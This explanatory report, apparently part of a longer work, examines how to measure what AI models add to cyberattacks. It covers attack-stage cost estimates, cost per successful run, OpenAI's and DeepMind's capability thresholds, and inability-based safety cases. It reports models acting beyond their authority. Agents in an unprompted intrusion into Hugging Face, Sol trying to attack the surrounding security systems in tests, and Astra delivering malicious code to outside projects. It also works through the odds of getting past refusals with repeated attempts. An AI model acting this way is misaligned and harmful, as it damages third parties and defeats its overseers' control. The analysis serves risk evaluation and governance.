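The inexperienced attacker who breached 14 companies had AI agents do work that once required skilled people. Researchers can also express a model's contribution to an attack as the money it saves on skilled labour. Tarn Valley would learn more from that figure than from a success rate on a cyber range, because most criminals won't attack a target if breaching it would cost more than they would gain.

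### What each stage costs an attacker

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposed measuring these savings stage by stage. The idea comes from inflation statistics, which track the price of a basket of goods, but here the basket contains typical cyberattacks. If a stage was too expensive for most attackers and AI makes it much cheaper, defenders should expect more attacks of that kind.

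To choose attack types, the researchers reviewed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks across over 20 countries. They selected seven, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws. Ten offensive-security experts at Google then estimated the cost of 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. For each stage, they estimated the working days and expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

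| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the exploit or malware) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

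SolarWinds alone raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. The shares are more informative than the dollar amounts, but they come from attacks that the researchers chose for their exceptional impact, and attackers would spend less effort on an ordinary target such as a food wholesaler. Pricing every hour at the same salary also ignores the fact that far fewer people can find an unknown flaw in a company's software than can read through its website.

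Rodriguez and colleagues tested the AI side of the comparison with 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the testing company Pattern Labs. In early 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection and attribution (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (6.25%). The researchers judged that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them fundamentally new abilities.

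Those scores are now only of historical interest. The model could issue just 30 commands per challenge, and its profile is almost the opposite of that of GPT-6 Astra, which was much better at exploiting flaws than at evasion on Irregular's narrow challenges. The reversal may be partly due to differences between the two sets of challenges. Solve rates also don't measure costs. The researchers used theirs to make a rough chart of where savings were likely, but did not publish how much an attacker would save.

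### The price of one success

If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c / p.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's cost for a 100-million-token run on its ranges as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A different model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 3 times in 10 on The Last Ones. As an illustration, if the $85 runs succeeded at that rate, each success would cost about $283. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. Those hours would cost $5,000 at $250 an hour, which is a salary of $500,000 divided by 2,000 working hours a year.

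| True success rate | Model cost per success | Expert's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (top of the 95% interval) | $130 | 38 |
| 30% | $283 | 18 |
| 7% (bottom of the interval) | $1,270 | 4 |

The model is cheaper across the whole interval, but ten runs are too few to tell whether it is 4 times or 38 times cheaper. An attacker with one chosen target should also budget more than the average cost, because a 95% chance of at least one success would take nine runs at the 30% rate ($765) and 44 at the interval's lowest rate (about $3,740).

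This calculation leaves out preparation, infrastructure and detection. Someone has to build the scaffold, choose the target and get into the network, because The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside. The phishing system that Heiding and colleagues built took an estimated 260 hours, or $65,000 at the same wage. That is $65 per attack if a criminal attacks a thousand companies and $6,500 if they attack ten. An attacker also needs servers and accounts that don't lead back to them. If they are detected, they may lose those servers and any further chance at the target, whereas c / p assumes that they can try again after every failure.

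A human attacker has most of these expenses too, so including them shrinks the model's cost advantage. Suppose they add $5,000 per success to both kinds of attack. The human attack then costs $10,000 and the AI attack $5,283, so the AI attack costs about half as much as the human one instead of one-eighteenth as much.

On Zero Energy, the model fees were lower than in the illustration. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and Thesis9 reports that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. If its success rate were at the bottom of the 95% interval, a success would still cost about $230. At these prices, model fees will rarely stop an attacker.

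### How developers turn results into decisions

Developers must decide when a model's hacking skill calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for cyber capability. The definition of High in the table follows SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
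| High | Help scale up operations through end-to-end automation, or automate the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | Develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a general goal | Sufficient safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |

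The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical, because Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

Sol later failed every run on Zero Energy, which supports that rating. But the intrusion into Hugging Face shows a gap in the rule. An unreleased research model carried out most of that intrusion, and the rule requires safeguards for a High model only once it is released. Only a Critical rating would have required them for a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

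OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time that summer. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to some training, which was also a response to the Hugging Face incident. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

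OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws that Kimi K3 had struggled with. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

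All of this evidence concerns writing exploits. The announcement doesn't describe a complete attack on an organisation's network, and the definition didn't require one, because either ability is enough for a Critical rating. The rating still involved judgement, since nobody has defined "many" or "hardened". In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. With a stricter reading of "many", OpenAI could have kept the model at High. It chose the safer rating, and AISI's results on Zero Energy three months later suggest that this was the right choice.

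OpenAI's November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both kept the Critical rating, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rating therefore no longer distinguishes OpenAI's strongest model from its second strongest, and OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical if it considers the safeguards sufficient.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts cyber under misuse, separately from harmful manipulation. A campaign that starts with a deceived payroll clerk and ends in Tarn Valley's database would fall under both headings. In February 2025, the framework set one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost of a high-impact attack. In the illustration above, the saving would meet such a threshold if only model fees were counted (18-fold), but not if $5,000 of other expenses were added to each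 side (less than twofold).

According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches a critical level, the developer must prepare safeguards and argue in writing that they reduce severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve that argument before general release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of the April 2026 version, describes it as an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of the 2025 revision of OpenAI's rules, which mostly don't state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. It raises particular concern about the cyber thresholds.

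The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. They listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might require stronger safeguards. This allowed Anthropic to respond to unforeseen abilities, but outsiders could not tell in advance what test result would delay a release.

### The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous

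OpenAI did not rate GPT-5.6 Sol as Critical, on the grounds that the model couldn't do what the definition describes. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. They would like developers to set out such reasoning in full as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

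Researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote a model version for hacking, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start from the claim that a model has no capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. In outline:

1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm (risk models).
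2. For each of these, there are test tasks that a model capable of the harm would be able to do (proxy tasks).
3. The testers gave the model the tools and resources that a real attacker would have (evaluation settings).
4. The model failed the tasks.

For Tarn Valley, the risk model might be that a criminal uses an AI agent to steal the customer database, and the proxy task might be The Last Ones. If an AI model with good tools and a large token budget can't finish that range, it probably can't steal the database either.

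After the 2026 results, developers can no longer claim that the strongest models fail, since Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones and AISI has seen two OpenAI models solve Zero Energy. Both tests began inside the network, so a developer could still argue that its model can't get in from outside. After the Hugging Face intrusion, that argument would be hard to defend for a model of similar strength.

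Failure on a test is also weaker evidence of inability than it seemed in 2024, because a larger token budget or a better scaffold can turn it into success. A developer can test with the best scaffold available, and someone can publish a better one a month later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that a safety case should last from the start of development until the system is retired, so a case based on inability would need new tests whenever tools improve. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it if those tests go badly.

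A badly chosen proxy task can also mislead. A developer using ExploitBench as the proxy for an attack on a small company would have wrongly cleared Kimi K3, which finished The Last Ones once.

Risk models that include only human attackers are incomplete, because nobody told the agents in the Hugging Face incident to attack the company. OpenAI now plans for both malicious users and a model's own unauthorised actions.

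None of this refutes the method. The template was offered as a proof of concept, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches a similar argument, explicitly does not claim that its sketch would be sufficient even for near-future systems. An inability case can still work for a weak model and a demanding task. For the leading models, developers have to argue that safeguards will stop a capable model from doing harm.

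OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker making ten different attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also runs automatic filters and monitors accounts, so the chance of getting past everything should be much lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the refusal rate alone. The rate can also get worse with a new model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had to adjust what the GPT-6.2 models refuse after their resistance declined.

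Evidence about a model's own conduct depends just as much on the test. When OpenAI tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to outside projects about four times as often as Sol. The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI emphasises that Astra respects explicit restrictions, and in AISI's tests one sentence limiting the scope stopped most of the attacks. If so, a safety case for Astra would depend on users stating such limits in their instructions.

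### Whole attacks or the costliest stage

Some researchers think testing for complete attacks is the wrong approach. If a criminal group can do everything except write exploits, a model that writes them supplies the missing skill, even if the model would fail halfway through a cyber range. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to look for the bottlenecks in an attack where AI would help most. Google's experts estimate that a 90% cut in the cost of weaponisation would reduce the cost of an average attack by about a third, while making the installation stage free would save only 3%. A completion rate wouldn't reflect either change if the model couldn't finish the remaining stages.

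The opposing argument is that skilled labour limits the number of attacks as long as people have to do any substantial part of the work. For example, a group with 2,000 skilled hours a month could carry out 20 attacks a month if each needed 100 hours, divided among the stages roughly as in the experts' estimates.

| What AI takes over | Skilled hours left per attack | Attacks per month |
|---|---|---|
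| Nothing | 100 | 20 |
| Weaponisation | 64 | 31 |
| Weaponisation and reconnaissance | 45 | 44 |
| Everything but an hour of supervision | 1 | 2,000 |

In this example, help at the costliest stage raises the number of attacks by about half, and near-complete autonomy raises it a hundredfold. With full autonomy, the group no longer needs skilled members, and only money, computing power and the supply of worthwhile targets limit the number of attacks. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

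But the table assumes a group that already has every skill. If no one in the group can write exploits, having AI take over weaponisation would raise the number of exploit-dependent attacks it can carry out from 0 to 31, and no measure of average hours would predict that. The bottleneck approach is therefore better than tests of whole attacks at identifying who gains a new ability, but worse at showing when the number of attacks could grow very quickly.

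Bottlenecks also change as AI makes individual stages cheaper. If weaponisation cost 90% less, its share of the total cost would fall from 36% to about 5%, and reconnaissance's share would rise from 19% to 28%. Google's experts gave their estimates for attackers without AI, so a developer who still ranked stages by those estimates in late 2026 could be focusing safeguards on a stage that AI has already made cheap.

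Astra's case supports measuring the costly stages for early warning. OpenAI rated the model as Critical on evidence about exploits three months before AISI published its result on a complete network, though AISI's pause in testing accounts for part of that delay. OpenAI's definition of Critical allows either kind of evidence, which is sensible as long as neither measure can stand in for the other. But it omits social engineering, a bottleneck that the seven-attack basket includes. A model that could reliably persuade Tarn Valley's clerk to reveal a password would not need an unknown flaw, and the exploit half of OpenAI's definition would not cover that ability.
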